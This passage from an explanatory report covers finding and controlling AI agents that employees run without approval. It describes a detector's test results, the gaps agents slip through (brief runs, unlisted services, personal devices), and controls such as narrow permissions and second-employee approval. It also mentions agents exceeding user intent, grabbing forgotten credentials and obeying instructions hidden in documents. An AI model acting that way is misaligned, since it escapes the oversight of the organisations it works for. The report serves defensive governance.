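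A bank that discovered 50 unapproved agents could make a first estimate of s by checking what each had created in the previous month and how much of that nobody had requested. Even a good estimate would measure only the number of artifacts. The model counts a script that renames files the same as an agent that can open every customer's file, so a change in the total may not reflect a change in the danger.

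## Detecting and governing unapproved AI agents

Unapproved agents are harder for a bank to find than chatbots. A list of installed software will include a commercial product such as the Claude desktop app, but not a short script that an analyst wrote to sort loan applications. Network monitoring may show an encrypted connection to an AI company without showing which program on the laptop opened it. Canale and Soulis built a free Windows program called Agent Detector that looks for agents on the laptop itself, and in November 2026 they tested it against simpler methods.

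### Why behaviour is not enough

Security software often recognises new malware by its behaviour, because nobody has yet listed its name. A similar rule could detect homemade agents by flagging any program that keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but it would also flag a script that downloads exchange rates and updates a report.

Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they do exactly the same things on the computer and differ only in the names of the software and of the service it contacts. If an AI agent and a harmless script are twins, a detector whose verdict depends only on what programs visibly do, leaving out those names, must give both the same verdict. It therefore either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the script.

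Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the argument is limited because ordinary scripts rarely behave exactly like real agents. For example, a language model streams its answer in small pieces, and an agent may run its next command just after the answer ends. A detector that measured such timing might distinguish agents from other automation without knowing any names. Canale and Soulis did not test one, so their results are evidence against simple behavioural rules but not against more refined ones.

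Agent Detector looks for programs that both contact an AI service on its 184-entry list and run commands. It also looks for traces, such as settings folders and records of recent use, left by 39 known tools. It doesn't read prompts or the contents of documents.

### What the test found

The 12 synthetic agents in the test were small programs designed to leave the same traces as real ones. Every few seconds, most of them called a real AI service with an invalid key, which the service rejected, and ran a harmless command. The test also included three AI components that don't count as agents: one imitated software for running a model on the laptop, one was an MCP server on its own, and one called a model but had no tools.

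Three of the nine benign workloads were twins, which ran the agents' scripts but contacted ordinary services such as a public software library. Five were routine programming tasks, and one was a harmless script with a leftover AI setting. Canale and Soulis ran each program five times on one Windows workstation with a standard user's rights. In the table, a program counts as flagged if a method flagged it in most of its runs.

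| Detection method | Agents flagged, out of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for programs that run scripts | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the installation of a software package. The broader rule also flagged a code editor and the program that displays the Windows desktop, both ordinary programs on the workstation. The list of names missed the agents because they were homemade, although it recognised commercial tools on the same machine. Agent Detector found all three AI components in every run.

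Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and when Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11. Five of the 21 agents and benign workloads had exposed errors in earlier versions of the detector, which Canale and Soulis then corrected. Success on those five shows that the corrections worked, but not how the detector would handle a program they had never seen. The test scans also ran within seconds of each agent's start, whereas the detector normally scans once an hour.

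Canale and Soulis also ran an agent that worked in short bursts and scanned it 40 times at random intervals. Fifteen scans (37.5%) detected it, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 54%. Suppose a loan officer uses such an agent for one hour each working day and the bank scans hourly. If each scan during that hour has an independent 37.5% chance of detecting the agent, the bank has about a 90% chance of finding it within a working week (1 − 0.625^5). But the scans may not be independent. In the main test, regular scans repeatedly hit the agent at nearly the same point in its cycle, so in some runs every scan missed it.

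The detector can also miss agents that run only briefly, that use a service not on its list, or that run where it can't scan, such as in the cloud or on a personal laptop. For some AI providers, the information that identifies a connection disappears within minutes, so an hourly scan often comes too late. A laptop with a clean report may therefore still have agents.

### What one workstation cannot show

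The test doesn't measure how many employees use unapproved agents, because Canale and Soulis started the agents themselves. It produced no false alarms on nine benign workloads, but that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 34% (the upper end of a 95% interval) even if the workloads had been a random sample of office software. They were mostly programming tasks, and none resembled the software that runs on a ward computer or a litigator's laptop.

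Even a low false alarm rate can matter in a large organisation. Suppose a bank has 10,000 laptops and 200 of them run an unapproved agent. A detector that finds 90% of the agents flags 180 laptops correctly. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, that adds 490 alerts, and nearly three-quarters of the total are false. A test with nine benign workloads can't rule out a 5% false alarm rate.

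Canale and Soulis propose running the detector silently on a pilot group for a few weeks and reporting only totals. This would measure false alarms among real staff and show how many agents the detector finds. Estimating how many it misses would require a second source, such as an anonymous survey of the same people.

### Informing users or blocking agents

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the tool, links to the employer's AI policy and prompts the user to tick a box. The window returns at every scan until the agent is gone, but Agent Detector doesn't block anything. Microsoft's security software for businesses can also find agents on laptops, but Canale and Soulis report that it relies on a list of named products and does not notify the user.

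They give three reasons for informing people instead of blocking the agent. Blocking may push staff to use devices the employer can't monitor. Most people who use unapproved agents mean no harm and may not know the rules. Other software can already block programs and websites, so a detector only needs to supply it with evidence.

These arguments are reasonable, but the test had no users, so it offers no evidence that the notice changes what anyone does. In the small trial by Elangovan and colleagues, warnings about chatbots raised awareness without necessarily changing behaviour much. An hourly notice could appear eight times in a working day, so people may soon tick the box without reading it. The employer can record the tick, but Canale and Soulis admit that this doesn't prove the person read the notice.

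A notice is too slow if an agent is already sending out customer files. The bank should cut off the agent's access at once and talk to the employee afterwards. Informing without blocking seems better suited to an agent that cannot reach confidential data, or to the first weeks of a new policy, when many people will not have heard of it.

Canale and Soulis explain that EU data protection law requires employers to tell employees what a monitoring tool collects and to collect only what is necessary. They add that an employer should expect to carry out a formal impact assessment for a detector that scans every laptop hourly. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before introducing such monitoring. These duties apply even though the detector reads no content, because hourly records of when an AI tool is active gradually show when each person works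 with it.

### Controls when nobody registers the agent

Most proposals for governing agents assume that the employer knows about them. Canale and Soulis observe that agent identifiers and activity logs depend on agents cooperating, which an unapproved agent on a laptop usually doesn't do. The loan officer in the earlier example, for instance, doesn't tell the bank about giving an agent a login that can open 3,000 customer files.

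**An inventory** lists each agent with its owner, purpose and access. An employee has no reason to add an agent that the bank never approved. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Snyk that its customers' security teams saw only about a third of the AI in their organisations. Scanning laptops can find some unregistered agents. The bank can also list the outside programs connected to its email and file systems, which usually record connections that employees make through the official permission screen. This list won't include an agent that uses an employee's ordinary login.

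A separate identity for the agent would let the bank distinguish the agent's actions from the officer's in its logs. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two staff members at NIST, the US standards agency, argues that every agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other national agencies makes a similar recommendation.

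An unregistered agent has no separate identity. The NIST staff say that people commonly let agents use their work credentials, and that this is a particular problem for financial transactions and health information, where institutions need to prove who did what. Giving approved agents separate identities might still help a little, because a bank could then rule them out when an officer's login opens hundreds of files in a few minutes.

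**Narrow and expiring permissions** keep working because the bank sets them on its own systems. If the officer can open only the 60 applications they are handling, an agent using the officer's login can't open the other 2,940. If the login expires at the end of the working day, an agent scheduled to run at 2 a.m. can't use it. The NIST staff warn especially about long-lived access keys, which often grant broad access and work for anyone who obtains them.

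Such limits can block legitimate work. A hospital doctor may urgently need the record of a patient who was never assigned to her, so the hospital has to allow emergency access and review it afterwards. Limiting one login also doesn't fully contain an agent. The NIST staff warn that an agent with little access may find forgotten credentials elsewhere and use them to get more.

**Human approval** for consequential actions is less reliable when the agent itself asks for it, because the officer can turn the requests off or click "allow" every time. The NIST staff call this repeated clicking consent fatigue and compare it to attacks that send people login requests until they approve one. They suggest that a person could approve a plan for the whole task, which would mean fewer interruptions, but this works only if the agent offers the feature.

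A bank can build approval into its own systems, for example by requiring a second employee to release a large payment or an export of more than 50 customer files. This works whether a person or an agent started the action. The second employee must use a different login, because an agent with the first employee's access could press a confirmation button meant for that employee.

An approved agent can send **action logs**, a history of its proposals and commands, to a central store, but the bank can't expect this from an unregistered agent. The bank's own systems will still record which files the agent's login opened and what it sent, which helps the bank work out whom to notify.

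A laptop scan could give limited help in showing whether the officer or the agent was acting. When Canale and Soulis scanned their workstation as administrator, the detector marked two AI background services as active. Both ran whether or not anyone was using their applications, so a record that an agent was active at two in the morning wouldn't prove that it opened the files.

**Stopping the agent** is simple if it has its own identity, because the bank can disable that identity and leave the officer's account alone. If the agent is unregistered, the bank has to suspend the officer's account and cancel any open sessions and access keys. This works without the officer's cooperation, but it locks the officer out. A hospital that did the same to a nurse mid-shift could put patients at risk, so it would need to give her another way to reach their records. Cutting off access doesn't remove files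 the agent has already copied, and the employer may have no power to delete software from a personal laptop.

### Official texts on agents

Official guidance mostly concerns agents that organisations choose to deploy. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA, the brokerage regulator, first discussed the risks of agents in its December 2025 annual report. It warned that agents might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, disclose sensitive data, or take so many steps that outcomes become hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict agents' actions.

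FINRA addressed those suggestions to "firms exploring and developing AI agents". It returned to the subject on 27 January 2026 (Orrick, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services*, 2026). Ruppert's FINRA post that month, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, listed six types of agent that firms were beginning to explore, including agents for fraud detection, market surveillance and trading. These are systems a firm would normally buy or build. The post created no new requirements but reminded firms that existing rules apply, so a brokerage that ignored its advisers' private agents could still have a supervision problem. In December 2026, Almazora reported that FINRA wants firms to tighten their controls on AI in the coming year.

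*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adopting technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly.

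Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies to organisations that deploy agents, including agents made by other companies. It is debatable whether a bank "deploys" an agent that an officer installed secretly. A similar question arises under the EU's AI Act, which since July 2026 has asked deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI. Canale and Soulis leave open whether an employer is the deployer of a tool its employee uses without authorisation.

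NIST has so far asked more questions about AI agents than it has answered. In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to identify agents, how to limit their permissions when nobody can fully predict what they will need, and how to make logs tamper-proof. They limited the proposed project to business uses in which an organisation can keep more control and visibility. They left untrusted outside agents for later and said that future work could cover agents run by individuals.

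The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session on 10 November. The notice still described the demonstration project as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre responsible, offers a summary of the comments and continues to invite more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the page uses instead of AI.)

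NIST's blog post comes closest to covering agents that staff install themselves. It describes companies and individuals running agents on local computers under ordinary user accounts because this is quick and convenient. It warns that such an agent can impersonate the user and act without the user's full understanding or consent, and recommends running it in a restricted environment where it can reach only part of the computer. This is good advice for an employee willing to follow it or an employer that controls the laptop, but the post doesn't cover how to find agents that staff conceal.

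No health regulator or legal professional body appears to have issued guidance on agents that staff install without approval, and the US banking agencies left agents out of their April 2026 model-risk guidance. Existing duties to protect confidential data and supervise staff still apply.

### Restrict access, approve agents or ban them

A bank could respond to unapproved agents by limiting what employees' logins can reach, quickly offering approved agents, or banning all agents. It can combine these measures but may not have the staff to do them all at once.

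A ban is the simplest response to announce, and Kakao and several Chinese state institutions restricted OpenClaw within months of its appearance. A ban makes sense when an agent is new, nobody has assessed it and the employer can stop it from running on office computers. It does little to control an agent on a personal laptop if the employer still lets staff open work accounts on that laptop.

Providing approved agents removes one reason for employees to use unapproved ones. Debevoise advises brokerages to consider training staff and providing approved generative AI tools to reduce unsupervised use. In Canale and Soulis's growth model, approved alternatives would lower the number of people who use unapproved agents. An approved agent can also have its own identity and central logs. But it can still follow instructions hidden in a document, and a bank that approves an agent in a hurry may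 give it far too much access.

A hypothetical bank illustrates the case for restricting access first. Each of its 100 loan officers runs an unapproved agent with a login that opens 3,000 files. The table compares a ban that removes 80 of the agents with permissions that limit each officer to 60 files.

| Measure | Agents remaining | Files each can open | Agents × files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
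| Ban | 20 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Narrower permissions | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Both | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |

The last column counts the ways an agent could reach a file, not expected leaks, and it counts a file once for each agent that can open it. It leaves out harmful actions. With narrower permissions, a hundred agents could still send wrong emails to their own applicants, and the ban would prevent more of those emails. The result also depends on how far the bank can narrow access. If each officer needed 1,500 files, narrower permissions would leave 150,000 ways to reach a file, and the ban would do better.

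Restricting access seems the best place to start in most banks and hospitals. It limits what an agent can do even if the employer hasn't found it, and it also limits dishonest employees and intruders with stolen passwords. The employer can then approve agents for tasks that need little access, while still banning them where they could reach the most sensitive records or take actions that are hard to undo. But restricting access is slow, particularly in organisations with old systems, so a temporary ban may be the only measure available in the first weeks.

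### What carries over from chatbots

Some lessons from chatbots apply to agents for the same reasons. Monitoring software on office computers also misses agents on personal devices, and an alert doesn't prove that data leaked. A policy on agents is unlikely to protect a firm from its regulator if the firm doesn't enforce it.

No published study appears to have measured whether approved agents reduce the use of unapproved ones. They might do so more effectively than approved chatbots, because an official agent could come already connected to the systems staff need. But using them might also show employees what agents can do and encourage some to install less restricted ones at home.

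Bans on agents may push less use onto personal devices than bans on chatbots do, provided the employer prevents those devices from opening work files. An employee can easily switch from a blocked chatbot to one on a phone. But an agent is useful mainly because it can reach work files, so moving it to a device that can't open them achieves little. This prediction is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

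The evidence on why employees hide their use of chatbots is also hard to apply to agents. An officer whose agent handles half the day's work may have more to hide, including how little time the job now takes. But the officer may also want help when the agent does something alarming, and a mistake is harder to conceal once the agent has emailed the wrong customer.

A bank could test some of this during the pilot that Canale and Soulis propose. After the silent weeks, it could show the notice to a random half of the departments and offer an approved agent to a separately chosen random half, so that some departments get both measures and some get neither. If the bank counted unapproved agents the same way throughout and surveyed staff anonymously about their personal devices, it could see whether either measure reduced the use of unapproved agents or only moved it to personal devices.
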